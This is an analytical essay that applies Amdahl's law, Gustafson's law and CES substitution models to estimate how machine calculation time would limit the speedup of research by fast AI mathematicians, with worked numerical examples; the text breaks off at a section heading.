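# How far calculation limits the speed of mathematical research: Amdahl's law applied to AI mathematicians

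## The question and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering for the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job when the rest takes as long as before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument behind it in 1967, in a dispute over parallel computers, and writers have since applied the law to other kinds of work.

Mathematical research can be analysed in the same way. Much of it is reasoning, and AI systems now reason well enough to settle famous problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists among the year's results the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that L. Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found in November with the company's model, Claude. But some of the work is running programs that go through cases, search for examples or produce tables of data. If AI mathematicians become far faster than human ones, how much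 will the running time of those programs limit their speed?

### A project of 100 days

In a hypothetical project lasting 100 days, thinking takes 95 days and calculation takes five. Thinking here means everything done by reasoning, whether by a person or an AI, and calculation means machine running time that the mathematics itself requires. If an AI replaces the mathematician and thinks 100 times faster, but the machine runs at the same speed, the thinking takes 0.95 days and the calculation still takes five. The project then finishes in 5.95 days, so the speedup (old time divided by new time) is about 16.8 rather than 100. Calculation's share of the project time rises from 5 percent to 84 percent.

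The general formula needs two lines:

New time = sT + (1 − s)T/N

S = T ÷ (new time) = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

T is the project's original length, and the calculation share, s, is the fraction of that time spent on calculation, which leaves 1 − s for thinking. Thinking becomes N times faster, and the whole project becomes S times faster. With s = 0.05 and N = 100, the formula gives S = 1/0.0595 ≈ 16.8, as in the example. As N grows without limit, S approaches a ceiling of 1/s, which is 20 here.

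Forecasts of very fast AI-driven progress depend on both this share and the AI's speed. In biomedicine, *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) found that the larger speedups in the literature were above 50 times for cognitive tasks but only above 10 times for physical ones, so laboratory work would limit the overall pace. Mathematics has no laboratory work, so if s is close to zero, it may be the field where faster thinking leads most directly to results. If s is 5 or 10 percent, calculation would limit progress in mathematics too.

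### What Amdahl argued in 1967

IBM had asked Amdahl to give a talk at that year's Spring Joint Computer Conference comparing a very fast single processor with the Illiac IV, a machine that Daniel Slotnick was proposing. In the Illiac IV, one control unit would make many arithmetic units carry out the same instruction at once. Amdahl objected that real programs contain both arithmetic that many units can share and housekeeping, such as moving data, that has to be done one step at a time however many units are available.

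According to Wolfe's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl estimated in the printed paper that about 40 percent of the instructions executed by programs of the day were inherently sequential. He thought that engineers might halve this share but would hardly ever cut it to a third of its size, and concluded that the speedup from parallel computing would peak between five and seven. For the Illiac IV, he estimated that the operating system would take 25 to 45 percent of the processor cycles, so that 64 processors would yield only a twofold to fourfold speedup, according to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015). With N = 64, the formula above gives a speedup of 3.8 at 25 percent and 2.2 at 45 percent.

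Four decades later, in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, Amdahl (2007) wrote his calculation as (S + P)/(S + P/16) for a version of the machine with 16 arithmetic units, where S is the sequential share and P is the parallel share. This is the same formula with different letters. He never called it a law. HPCwire credits the name to Willis Ware, who used it in a RAND report three years after the debate.

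The argument at the conference became heated, but by Amdahl's account nobody challenged the formula. Some listeners disputed his range for the parallel part, which went no higher than 50 percent and which they thought a bit low. They had a point. Wolfe, who would like to retire the law altogether, observes that programmers have since learned to write highly parallel programs, and that today's speedups are much larger than Amdahl foresaw. The limit on mathematical research likewise depends on the value of s and whether it stays constant, and people will probably dispute those rather than the formula.

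The formula also gives only a limit, because many things besides the sequential share can slow a machine down. Wolfe warns against reading it as a model of actual performance, and the Illiac IV supports the warning. The textbook chapter *Historical Perspective and Further Reading* records that the builders completed a quarter of the planned machine, and that it reached at best 15 million arithmetic operations a second, against a predicted 1,000 million for the full design.

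The algebra is not specific to processors, though. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, describe the law as the maximum speedup from improving only part of a system. If a program spends 75 percent of its time in one function, making that function infinitely fast makes the program at most four times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to AI in hardware design. If writing a candidate design takes 20 percent of a project and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole project is only 1.235 times faster. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), AI agents take the place of the processors, and the part that does not speed up is human thought about whatever is new in the task. The question about AI mathematicians reverses these roles, since thinking becomes the fast part and running a machine becomes the slow one.

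Applying the formula to mathematics involves two assumptions that may not hold. One is that the project stays the same. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a faster machine usually take on a bigger problem. The other is that thinking and calculation take turns, which they often don't. Suppose the five-day run in the example had gone on in the background while the mathematician thought about something else, so that the project took 95 days and nobody waited for the machine. If thinking were 100 times faster, the reasoning would take less than a day, but the project would still take five days because of the run.

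### The parts of mathematical research

Mathematicians do not agree on how to divide their work into parts. Liu describes a loop of six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. *First Proof* (2026), a test in which mathematicians set AI systems ten questions from their own research, lists choosing questions, developing new theories, and finding and proving answers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a cycle of discovery, proof and refutation. To find where machines run, it helps to separate exploring from conjecturing, and proving from checking.

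| Part of research | What it consists of | Calculation it can involve |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Deciding which problems deserve the effort | Very little |
| Exploring examples | Working out particular cases to see what happens | Numerical experiments, large tables of cases |
| Conjecturing | Guessing a general statement | Searching for a formula, testing the guess on many cases |
| Proving | Finding an argument that settles the statement | Working through a finite list of cases, searching for a counterexample |
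| Checking | Making sure the argument is right | Running a proof checker, rerunning programs |
| Explaining | Getting other people to understand it | Very little |

Four of the six parts can involve calculation, but some need much more than others. Exploration often needs almost none. *A Human-AI Collaborative Workflow for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes small numerical experiments, in Python or MATLAB, that test a conjecture on boundary cases to rule out weak ideas before anyone tries to prove them. Such small checks would add very little to s.

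Testing a conjecture can take more calculation. The polynomial xⁿ − 1 splits into factors, one of which is the nth cyclotomic polynomial. Computers confirmed that for every n below 10,000, no other factor had a coefficient larger than the largest in this one. A bigger search found that the rule fails at n = 14,235. Studying the first 10,000 cases alone would not have revealed the failure, although a mathematician with the right theory might have found it without the search.

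The classic example in proving is the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. As Liu points out, humans devised the strategy. It reduced the problem to finitely many cases, which a computer then checked.

Mathematicians used to check proofs by reading their colleagues' arguments. Checking can now also be done by calculation if the proof is formal, meaning that it spells out every definition and step in a machine-readable language such as Lean. In proof checking, a small trusted program tests mechanically that each step follows from the ones before. This takes computing time, because formal proofs can be very long. Liu puts the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis proof at about 17 million lines.

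Explaining results belongs on the list even though it needs hardly any calculation. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a problem solver's job includes making results understandable to the mathematical community, as well as generating and verifying proofs. If the readers are human, that part does not get 100 times faster just because the AI thinks that much faster. Explaining counts as thinking, so it falls outside s. But using a single N for all thinking is then a simplification that overstates the speedup.

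### Calculation and inference compute

An AI mathematician is a program, so its thinking also takes machine time. This inference compute, the computing used to run an AI model while it reasons, counts as thinking and is not included in s.

Inference compute is fairly easy to tell apart from calculation in current systems. Liu describes an AI agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model. The model reads its context (the text in front of it) and produces more text, a word or part of a word at a time. When that text contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. The time the model spends producing text is thinking. If the request was to run a program over two million cases, the program's running time is calculation. A literature search also uses a tool, but it belongs with thinking,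 as a mathematician's trip to the library would.

Both kinds of computing may happen in the same building, on similar chips and on the same bill, so it is fair to ask why the distinction matters. The reason is what "faster AI" means. An AI that thinks 100 times faster is one whose inference takes a hundredth of the time, and N already includes that gain. Counting inference compute as calculation would push s for an AI mathematician close to 100 percent, and the formula would then imply that faster AI could never speed up mathematics at all. (How far extra thinking can stand in for missing calculation is a separate matter, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution.)

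Some systems mix thinking and calculation. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a model repeatedly proposes mathematical constructions, which is thinking, and a program scores them, which is calculation. The word "search" can also refer to either one. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes proving as a search for a path from known facts to the statement, and an AI may try a thousand such paths. If the model tries them by reasoning, all thousand attempts are thinking and use inference compute.

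Writing and debugging code also count as thinking. This matters most when mathematicians describe their own work. Someone who reports three weeks "on the computer" may have spent two of them writing the program and most of the third finding out why it gave nonsense, while the final run took one night. Only the running time counts toward s, which here means that night plus the time taken by the failed runs. An AI that writes correct code in minutes removes nearly all of the three weeks.

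### Measuring the time

Reports of large calculations usually give processor-hours, which add up the work of all the processors, but s is a share of elapsed time, which is how long the mathematician waits. If the five-day run in the invented project was spread across 1,000 processors, it used 120,000 processor-hours, or nearly 14 years of work for one processor, but the mathematician waited five days. On 10,000 processors the wait might fall to half a day, provided the job can be divided evenly among them. Some calculations can't be fully divided because they have steps that must run in order, which was Amdahl's original concern.

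Latency is the time one problem takes, and throughput is the number of problems finished per year. The formula for S, as used above, applies to latency. An AI that finishes a project every 5.95 days finishes about 61 a year. A thousand copies, each with its own machine, would finish about 61,000, but any single project would still take 5.95 days. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to Liu. That figure is a measure of throughput, and it can't be used to work out how long a given problem took.

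The ceiling depends most on the last distinction. Suppose someone wants the sum of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and sets a machine to add them one by one. The running time would count towards s as calculation, but half of 1,000,000 × 1,000,001 gives the same answer in one step. The million additions were needed only because the person lacked that idea. Irreducible calculation is calculation that no better idea or algorithm could shorten or avoid. A value of s taken from past projects includes both avoidable and irreducible calculation, because it is based on the methods mathematicians had. It therefore gives the right ceiling for an AI that follows the same methods faster, but that ceiling may be much too low for an AI that finds better methods.

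## What a fixed share of calculation would imply

Suppose AI mathematicians think faster but use today's methods and machines. The calculation share s then determines how much faster research can go, and small differences in s change that limit a lot.

### Ceilings for five shares

| Calculation share (s) | Speedup if thinking is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Ceiling (1/s) |
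|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

When thinking is only 10 times faster, it hardly matters whether s is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, because thinking still takes up most of the time. At 1,000 times faster, the two shares give speedups of 91 and 500. A project reaches half its maximum speedup when thinking and calculation take equally long, which happens at N = (1 − s)/s. For s = 5 percent, that is N = 19. At the same s, going from N = 100 to N = 1,000 only raises the speedup from 16.8 to 19.6.

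Forecasters have suggested values of N in this range. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* took about 100 as the possible maximum for cognitive tasks and asked survey respondents whether that was too high. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines AI researchers who work 50 times faster than humans, partly because they work through the night. With s at 5 percent, N = 50 gives a speedup of 14.5. Doubling N to 100 would raise the speedup only to 16.8, while keeping N at 50 and cutting s to 1 percent would raise it to 34.

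The shift from thinking to calculation already appears in AI agents. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) timed agents on two computers, one of which had a faster GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. In one workload, the model's processing took 88 percent of the total time on the slower GPU and 77 percent on the faster one. The rest, mainly tools running on ordinary processors, rose from 12 to 23 percent. If the tools took equally long on both computers, the model ran 2.2 times faster on the faster GPU, but the whole job ran only 1.9 times faster.

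### Parallel and serial calculation

The table assumes that calculation takes as long as it always did, but more machines can shorten it if they can share the work. Let p be the share of the original project time that goes to calculation of this parallel kind, and q the share that goes to serial calculation, whose steps have to run in order. Together they make up s. If the available hardware grows by a factor H, the speedup is

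S = 1/((1 − s)/N + p/H + q)

In the 100-day project with N = 100, suppose all five days of calculation are parallel and the AI gets ten times as many machines. The calculation then takes half a day and the project takes 1.45 days, a speedup of about 69. This exceeds the ceiling of 20 because that ceiling assumes the amount of hardware stays fixed. If one of the five days is serial, the project takes 2.35 days and the speedup is about 43. With unlimited hardware and infinitely fast thinking, the ceiling is 1/q, which is 100 when one day is serial.

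Factoring a large number takes both kinds of calculation. The RSA numbers are products of two large primes, published as factoring challenges. The usual methods begin with sieving, which collects a huge number of arithmetical relations, and each machine can search its own range without waiting for the others. A matrix calculation then combines the relations, and the machines have to keep exchanging results during this step.

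Factoring RSA-250, a 250-digit number, took 2,450 core-years of sieving and 250 of matrix work, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). A core-year is one processor core running for a year. Tens of thousands of machines finished the job in a few months, so even the matrix work must have run on many cores at once. The line between p and q therefore depends partly on how much effort programmers put in.

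Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* is a program that factors numbers on GPUs. For a 155-digit number, it used 64 GPUs for the sieving but only one for the matrix and the final steps. On a 100-digit number, sieving took between 77 and 91 percent of the elapsed time, depending on the chip. Speeding up only the sieving could therefore make the whole factorisation at most 4 to 11 times faster.

Some calculations are serial by design. In 1999 Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, set a puzzle that he meant to take 35 years to solve. The solver starts with 2, squares it, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a published number n, then repeats the process on each new remainder, for about 80 trillion squarings in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a second computer would not speed up the work (Rivest 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*).

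Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved the puzzle in 2019 after a little over three years of computation on an ordinary PC processor. A second team needed about two months. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the team did the same number of squarings but used a better squaring algorithm and a programmable chip. So q can shrink as well, though only if each step gets faster. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of n, as Rivest did when he set the puzzle, can also take a shortcut, so a calculation may be serial only for people who lack some piece of knowledge.

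Complexity theorists think there are calculations that nobody could split up, whatever they knew. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem parallel if a reasonable number of processors (polynomial in the problem's size) can solve it in a number of steps that grows very slowly with its size (as a power of its logarithm). They call any other problem inherently serial. Their standard example is finding the output of a network of logic gates with given inputs, where each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time can be translated into this one, so a fast parallel method for it would give a fast parallel method for all of them. Liu and colleagues assume that no such method exists, which is widely believed but not proved.

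They also mention two limits to the idea, both of which matter for mathematics. A problem that is serial in the worst case may have many instances that split up easily. And for the hardest problems, where the work grows exponentially, the amount of work is a bigger obstacle than the order in which it must be done. I expect many searches in mathematics to be of this sort. If a mathematician has to check a trillion separate cases, each can go to a different machine, so nearly all of s is p and the only obstacle is the number of cases.

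The search for very large primes runs many serial tests in parallel. Mersenne primes are primes that are one less than a power of two. The largest known one, with exponent 136,279,841, came from Luke Durant's project in October 2024. According to GIMPS (2024), the volunteer network behind the search, Durant had thousands of GPUs in 17 countries testing candidates for nearly a year. A GPU in Dublin reported the prime, and another in Texas confirmed it the next day. Testing that one candidate takes about 136 million squarings in a row. Extra GPUs don't speed up that sequence, but they allow more candidates to be tested at once. At its peak, the project tested about 12 times as many numbers as all other participants combined, according to Scientific American's *Record-Breaking Prime Number, 41 Million Digits Long, Blows Mathematicians' Mind*.

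### Faster AIs and more AIs

A higher N shortens each project, while extra copies of the AI mainly increase the number of projects finished in a given time. Copies can also work together on one project, but only as far as the thinking can be split into separate tasks.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that economists' models usually ignore this limit. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. No number of extra engineers would double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements one after another. Trammell expects AIs to be easier to coordinate than people, though, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes a related point with Brooks's law, a rule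 from software engineering that communication grows with the square of the number of people on a project. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, while a thousand form nearly half a million.

Liu and colleagues cite some evidence from mathematics too. In tests on four mathematical benchmarks, a model scored better when it reasoned in one long chain than when it took a majority vote over many shorter answers with the same total amount of text. But voting is a crude way for copies to cooperate, and a team that divided up the lemmas of a proof might do much better.

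Extra copies could shorten a single project by speeding up the thinking. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* in effect assumes an exponent of 0.3 when a workforce grows from 4,000 to 200,000, so that having 50 times as many researchers is worth about as much as having the original number work 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2 times faster. This is a guess about AI research, used here as an illustration. In the 100-day project with N = 100, it would cut the thinking from 0.95 days to about 0.3. The project would then take 5.3 days instead of 5.95, because the calculation would still take five days.

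Copies of an AI mathematician also need chips, and calculation often needs the same ones. In September 2026, Weis announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored a 270-digit number with Claude's help. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026), or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. The GPUs were otherwise idle (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). If AI mathematicians were using every GPU, a run like this would mean switching off some of the mathematicians for ten days.

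To see the effect on throughput, suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, and an average project uses 40 chip-days of inference and 60 of calculation. The centre can finish ten projects a day, however many copies of the AI are available. If inference took no compute, it could finish 16.7 a day, an improvement of only two thirds. This is Amdahl's law applied to shares of chip time instead of elapsed time. A calculation that takes one night on 10,000 chips barely lengthens its own project, but it can delay many others.

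Too many ideas can also overload the machines that test them. For hardware design, *Between Spark and Silicon* gives the condition that the arrival rate of candidates, times the average machine time per test, divided by the number of machines, must stay below one. If 100 machines each need two hours per test, they finish 50 tests an hour. If AIs send them 60 conjectures an hour, the queue grows by ten every hour. The AIs would do better to think more about which conjectures are worth testing.

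### A mix of projects

An average value of s can be misleading. Suppose a field has ten projects of 100 days each. Nine need no calculation, and the tenth is half calculation. The average share is 5 percent, as in the earlier example. With N = 100, each of the nine finishes in one day, but the tenth takes 50.5 days and could never take less than 50 days on the same machines.

The speedup of the whole field depends on how the projects are connected:

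| How the projects are connected | Old time | New time | Speedup | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mathematicians work side by side, and a theorem needs all ten results | 100 days | 50.5 days | 2.0 | 2 |
| Nine projects can start only after the calculation-heavy one ends, and then run side by side | 200 days | 51.5 days | 3.9 | 4 |
| One mathematician does all ten in turn | 1,000 days | 59.5 days | 16.8 | 20 |
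| Everyone drops the calculation-heavy project and works on the others | 100 days | 1 day | 100 | None |

The usual formula with s = 5 percent applies only to a mathematician who works through all ten projects in turn. If someone needs all the results together, the slowest project determines when they are ready, so the ceiling on the field's speedup is 2, even though nine of the ten projects need no machine time. If mathematicians can switch to other problems, calculation puts no ceiling on the speedup, but the abandoned problem stays unsolved.

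Mathematicians have a lot of freedom in choosing problems, so a strict ceiling of 2 for the whole of mathematics seems unlikely to me. But they might run short of good problems that need no calculation, and some calculations produce tables that many people rely on. We could not distinguish these cases from a survey that reported only the average share.

### Bigger problems

Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law because people with faster machines take on bigger problems. His objection came from work at Sandia National Laboratories, where his group ran three physical simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula predicts a speedup of roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

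They got these figures by making the problem bigger as they added processors. As Gustafson explains, users with a more powerful machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the program again takes as long as they are willing to wait. Serial parts such as loading the program take about as long as before. He therefore kept the running time fixed instead of the problem:

Scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)N

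For mathematics, s′ is the share of the AI's time on the new, larger project that it spends on calculation. With s′ = 0.05 and N = 100, the scaled speedup is about 95. If the AI works for 100 days, it spends five on calculation and 95 on thinking. A human would need 9,500 days for the same thinking and five for the calculation, or 9,505 days in total.

This result is consistent with Amdahl's law. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two laws are mathematically the same and attributed the long dispute to misunderstandings. In the example, calculation would take up five of the human's 9,505 days, so s for the larger project is about 0.05 percent. With that value, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 95. The remaining disagreement is about which projects people will choose.

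Gustafson's reply works only if calculation grows more slowly than thinking as projects get bigger. In computing, the serial part of a job often does grow more slowly than the rest. *Parallel algorithms in linear algebra* (2010) gives the example of N-by-N matrices, where the arithmetic can grow as N³ while the serial reading and writing of data grows only as N², so the serial share shrinks as the matrices get bigger.

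In mathematics, calculation may or may not grow with the amount of thinking. An AI might spend its extra thought on developing a theory, which may need no computer calculation. It might also come up with a hundred times as many conjectures and want to test each of them on a computer. Suppose it has 100 days and thinks 100 times faster. If calculation stays at five days, the new project can contain 100 times as much thinking as the old one. If calculation grows in proportion to thinking, the factor is 16.8, as Amdahl's formula gives for s = 5 percent. If calculation grows with the square of the thinking, the factor is 4.4.

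Faster growth of this kind is quite plausible for searches, because the next case often takes much more computation than the last. An algorithm whose running time grows as the cube of the problem's size takes eight times as long on a problem twice as big. Gustafson's argument is therefore much more encouraging for an AI that builds theories than for one that extends tables and searches.

### Calculation in the background

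If the five-day calculation runs in the background, nobody waits for it and the measured calculation share is zero. The formula then predicts a speedup of 100 for N = 100, but the calculation still takes five days, so the project only goes from 95 days to five, a speedup of 19.

With complete overlap, the new time is the longer of the thinking time and the calculation time. The speedup equals N until N reaches 19, then stops rising. A survey that asked mathematicians how long they wait for computers would therefore miss some calculation that overlaps with thinking now but would limit the speedup later. As *Between Spark and Silicon* points out for hardware design, adding up the running times of separate tools isn't enough to predict elapsed time. The prediction also depends on which tasks depend on which, and when each began and ended.

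AI systems can overlap the two as well. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes agents in which ordinary processors run tools while GPUs continue the reasoning. But overlap can at best halve the time, because the longer task takes at least half of their combined time. In the 100-day project with N = 100, it only cuts the time from 5.95 days to five. Often it saves nothing, because the AI can't decide what to do next until it sees the result.

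An AI can work on other projects while a calculation runs. With 0.95 days of thinking and five days of calculation per project, it could keep about six projects going at once if each had its own machine. It would then finish about 384 projects a year instead of 61.

### What the argument assumes

The fixed-share argument holds only if the amount of calculation stays the same. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between the serial and parallel parts among the original law's assumptions, and objects that modern computers no longer fit those assumptions. For mathematics, the fixed split looks like the weakest assumption, since an AI may find better algorithms or choose its runs more carefully. If it halved the five days of calculation in the example, the maximum speedup would rise from 20 times to 40 times.

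The research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, and they expected something similar in their own field. They thought that waiting for experiments to run would hold back even a very large AI workforce, but that such a workforce could learn much more from the same amount of computing. Overall, they thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

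The argument also assumes that hardware stays the same, that thinking and calculation do not overlap, and that s holds for the projects whose results people need. More hardware raises the ceiling on speedup. Calculations that run unnoticed in the background during thinking lower it, as does dependence on a few calculation-heavy projects.

Finally, it assumes that all thinking speeds up equally. Suppose five of the 95 days of thinking go to discussions with a human colleague, who is no faster than before. With N = 100, the project then takes 0.9 days of AI thinking, five days of discussion and five of calculation. The speedup is 9.2, and the ceiling is 10 instead of 20.

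## Models in which thinking and calculation can replace each other

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of calculation. But mathematicians can often choose between thinking longer and running a bigger program. Economists have a standard formula for choices like this, and it can give a much higher limit on the speedup than Amdahl's law does, or no limit.

### The CES function

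The CES function (short for constant elasticity of substitution) combines two inputs into one output:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Economists usually use K for machinery, L for labour and Y for output. For mathematics, K can be the speed of calculation, L the speed of thinking and Y the pace of research, with all three starting at 1. The weight α measures how much calculation matters at the start. If calculation gets 1 percent faster from there, Y rises by α percent. In the 100-day project with five days of calculation, α is therefore 0.05, the same as s.

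The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 0.5 and the price of thinking falls 10 percent relative to that of calculation, researchers raise their ratio of thinking to calculation by about 5 percent. When ρ = 1, the function is a weighted average, and enough thinking could make up for any shortage of calculation. If ρ is below zero, a fixed amount of either input caps output, however much of the other is added.

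To find the limit, keep K at 1 and let L grow. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero (for ρ = −1 it is simply 1/L). Only α is left inside the brackets, so

Ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

If calculation also became ten times faster, this ceiling would be ten times higher.

Amdahl's law is the case ρ = −1, or σ = 1/2. With K = 1 and L = N, the function becomes Y = 1/(α + (1 − α)/N), which is the earlier formula for S with α in place of s.

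σ isn't zero here, even though Amdahl's project needs the same five days of calculation however fast the thinking is. This is because K and L are speeds. Faster thinking takes fewer days, so a mathematician who does one project after another can spend more of the year on calculation. If the machines were already running day and night, faster thinking would add nothing. That case is the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity, where Y is the smaller of K and L.

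The table shows what happens for α = 5 percent and different values of ρ:

| ρ | σ | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 0.50 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 56 | 250 | About 1,800 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 69 | 500 | 3.2 million |
| 0 | 1 | 79 | 708 | None |

(At ρ = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so economists use its limit, K^α × L^(1−α), known as the Cobb–Douglas function.)

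The ceiling depends much more on ρ than on α. Halving α from 5 to 2.5 percent doubles the ceiling in Amdahl's law, while changing ρ from −1 to −0.4 with α at 5 percent makes it about 90 times higher. Even a project that is half calculation has a ceiling of 32 if ρ is −0.2, which is higher than the 20 that Amdahl's law gives for a project that is 5 percent calculation. So even a careful measurement of s isn't enough to determine how fast mathematics could go.

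Thinking would have to become enormously faster to get near the higher ceilings, though. With ρ = −1, a project reaches half its ceiling when thinking is 19 times faster. With ρ = −0.2, thinking would have to be about 34 billion times faster. At N = 100, going from ρ = −1 to −0.4 more than triples the speedup, but going from −0.4 to 0 adds only about 40 percent. For AIs of the speeds that forecasters discuss, whether thinking can replace calculation moderately well matters much more than whether it can do so almost perfectly.

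### Jones's model of research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a related model for research in general, which treats a research project as a large set of tasks. How much AI speeds up the project depends on the share of the tasks that AI does, how good it is at them, and how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest. Jones writes the strength of these bottlenecks as θ, which is the same parameter as ρ because his formula is a CES function with many inputs instead of two.

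With θ = 1, the results of the tasks combine as an ordinary average. With θ = −1, they combine as a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to low values. In a talk published by the San Francisco Fed as *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones illustrated his point that "bottlenecks kill infinities" with a project in which half of the tasks become infinitely productive while the productivity of the other half stays at 1. The project's overall productivity is then only 2, the harmonic mean of one and infinity.

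In the paper, the research group can also reallocate its fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. Suppose θ = −1 and the group spends a third of its budget on machines, a rough figure Jones takes from American and international statistics. If the machines became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law with the same shares gives a speedup of only 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

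The difference comes from the money that the group no longer needs to spend on machines. When the budget is divided optimally, machine tasks account for a third of both the delay and the spending. Removing that delay makes progress 1.5 times faster. The group can then move the machines' third of the budget to the human tasks, which raises spending on those from two thirds to all of it. This makes progress another 1.5 times faster, for a total speedup of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

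For any negative ρ, if x is the share of the budget that went to the tasks that are now infinitely productive, the ceiling is

(1 − x)^(1/ρ) × 1/(1 − x)

The first factor is the ordinary CES ceiling, and the second comes from moving the budget. With ρ = −1 the two factors are equal, so moving the budget squares the ceiling in Amdahl's law.

AI could also take over tasks that people do now. If infinitely capable machines took over 90 percent of the human tasks, the tasks left to people would be ones that originally got 2/3 × 1/10 = 1/15 of the budget, and the ceiling would be 15² = 225. If the machines took over only a quarter of the human tasks, the ceiling would be 4. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With θ = −1, progress can't become ten times faster until AI does about half of the tasks that humans do now.

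Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found a limit of the same form for AI research. In this model, the numbers of human researchers and chips are fixed, but both can move between tasks as needed. If AI can do a fraction a of the tasks, then even an unlimited supply of AI labour can't raise research capacity above (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the humans could do alone. For a = 90 percent and σ = 1/2, that is 100 times. Widening the range of tasks AI can do isn't enough by itself, because if AI labour stays scarce, the same chips have to cover more tasks and each task gets less. These chips run the AI's reasoning. Tadepalli leaves out the computing that experiments need, and notes that it could be a bottleneck of its own.

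Jones bases his argument that bottlenecks are strong partly on what happened when computers took over calculation. He told the San Francisco Fed that a regression on a million observations would take him his entire life by hand, while software does it in seconds. Yet economics has not sped up by nearly that much, which is good evidence that abundant calculation doesn't easily replace ideas. AI mathematicians would instead make thinking abundant, and this evidence doesn't show that abundant ideas can't replace calculation. A CES function assumes that replacement is equally easy in both directions, because its elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same for every mix of the inputs.

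### Moving chips from thinking to calculation

An AI mathematician's budget consists largely of chips, which it can move between thinking and calculation. Suppose the 100-day project has 100 chips, with 95 running the AI and five doing the calculation. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 5.95 days, as before, but the AI's 95 chips are idle for five of those days. If the AI uses them for the calculation too, the calculation takes a quarter of a day instead of five days. The whole project then takes 1.2 days, a speedup of 83 instead of 16.8. The maximum possible speedup from faster thinking rises from 20 to 400, which is the square of 20, as in Jones's formula.

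Mathematics has an advantage over fields that depend on physical equipment, because many chips that run AI can be switched to calculation when the thinking is done. Jones gives the example of a field where AI does only half of the machine tasks, and instruments it can't replace, such as telescopes and particle accelerators, do the rest. Even infinitely good AI then makes progress only 1.44 times faster.

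*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) uses a CES function to argue that the gains from more intelligence level off in the economy as a whole. The inputs are intelligence, meaning anything people can do virtually, and physical production. The paper assumes that each input needs the other and that robots improve much more slowly than AI. The first assumption may hold for thinking and calculation, but the second looks wrong for them, because calculation runs on chips, as AI does. If demand for AI leads to more and faster chips, calculation (K) rises along with thinking (L), and the ceiling rises in proportion to K.

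Moving chips to calculation speeds up only the parallel part of it. If one of the five days is serial, the project takes 2.15 days, and the ceiling is 83 instead of 400. Some programs also run badly on the chips that run AI models, so someone has to rewrite them first, though an AI could do that quickly.

The gain also depends on the share of chips used for calculation at the start. In the example that share was 5 percent, so moving the rest to calculation gave it 20 times as many chips. If the share had been half, calculation could have gained only twice as many. A field of mathematics that already used most of its chips for calculation would gain little from moving the rest.

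### New methods

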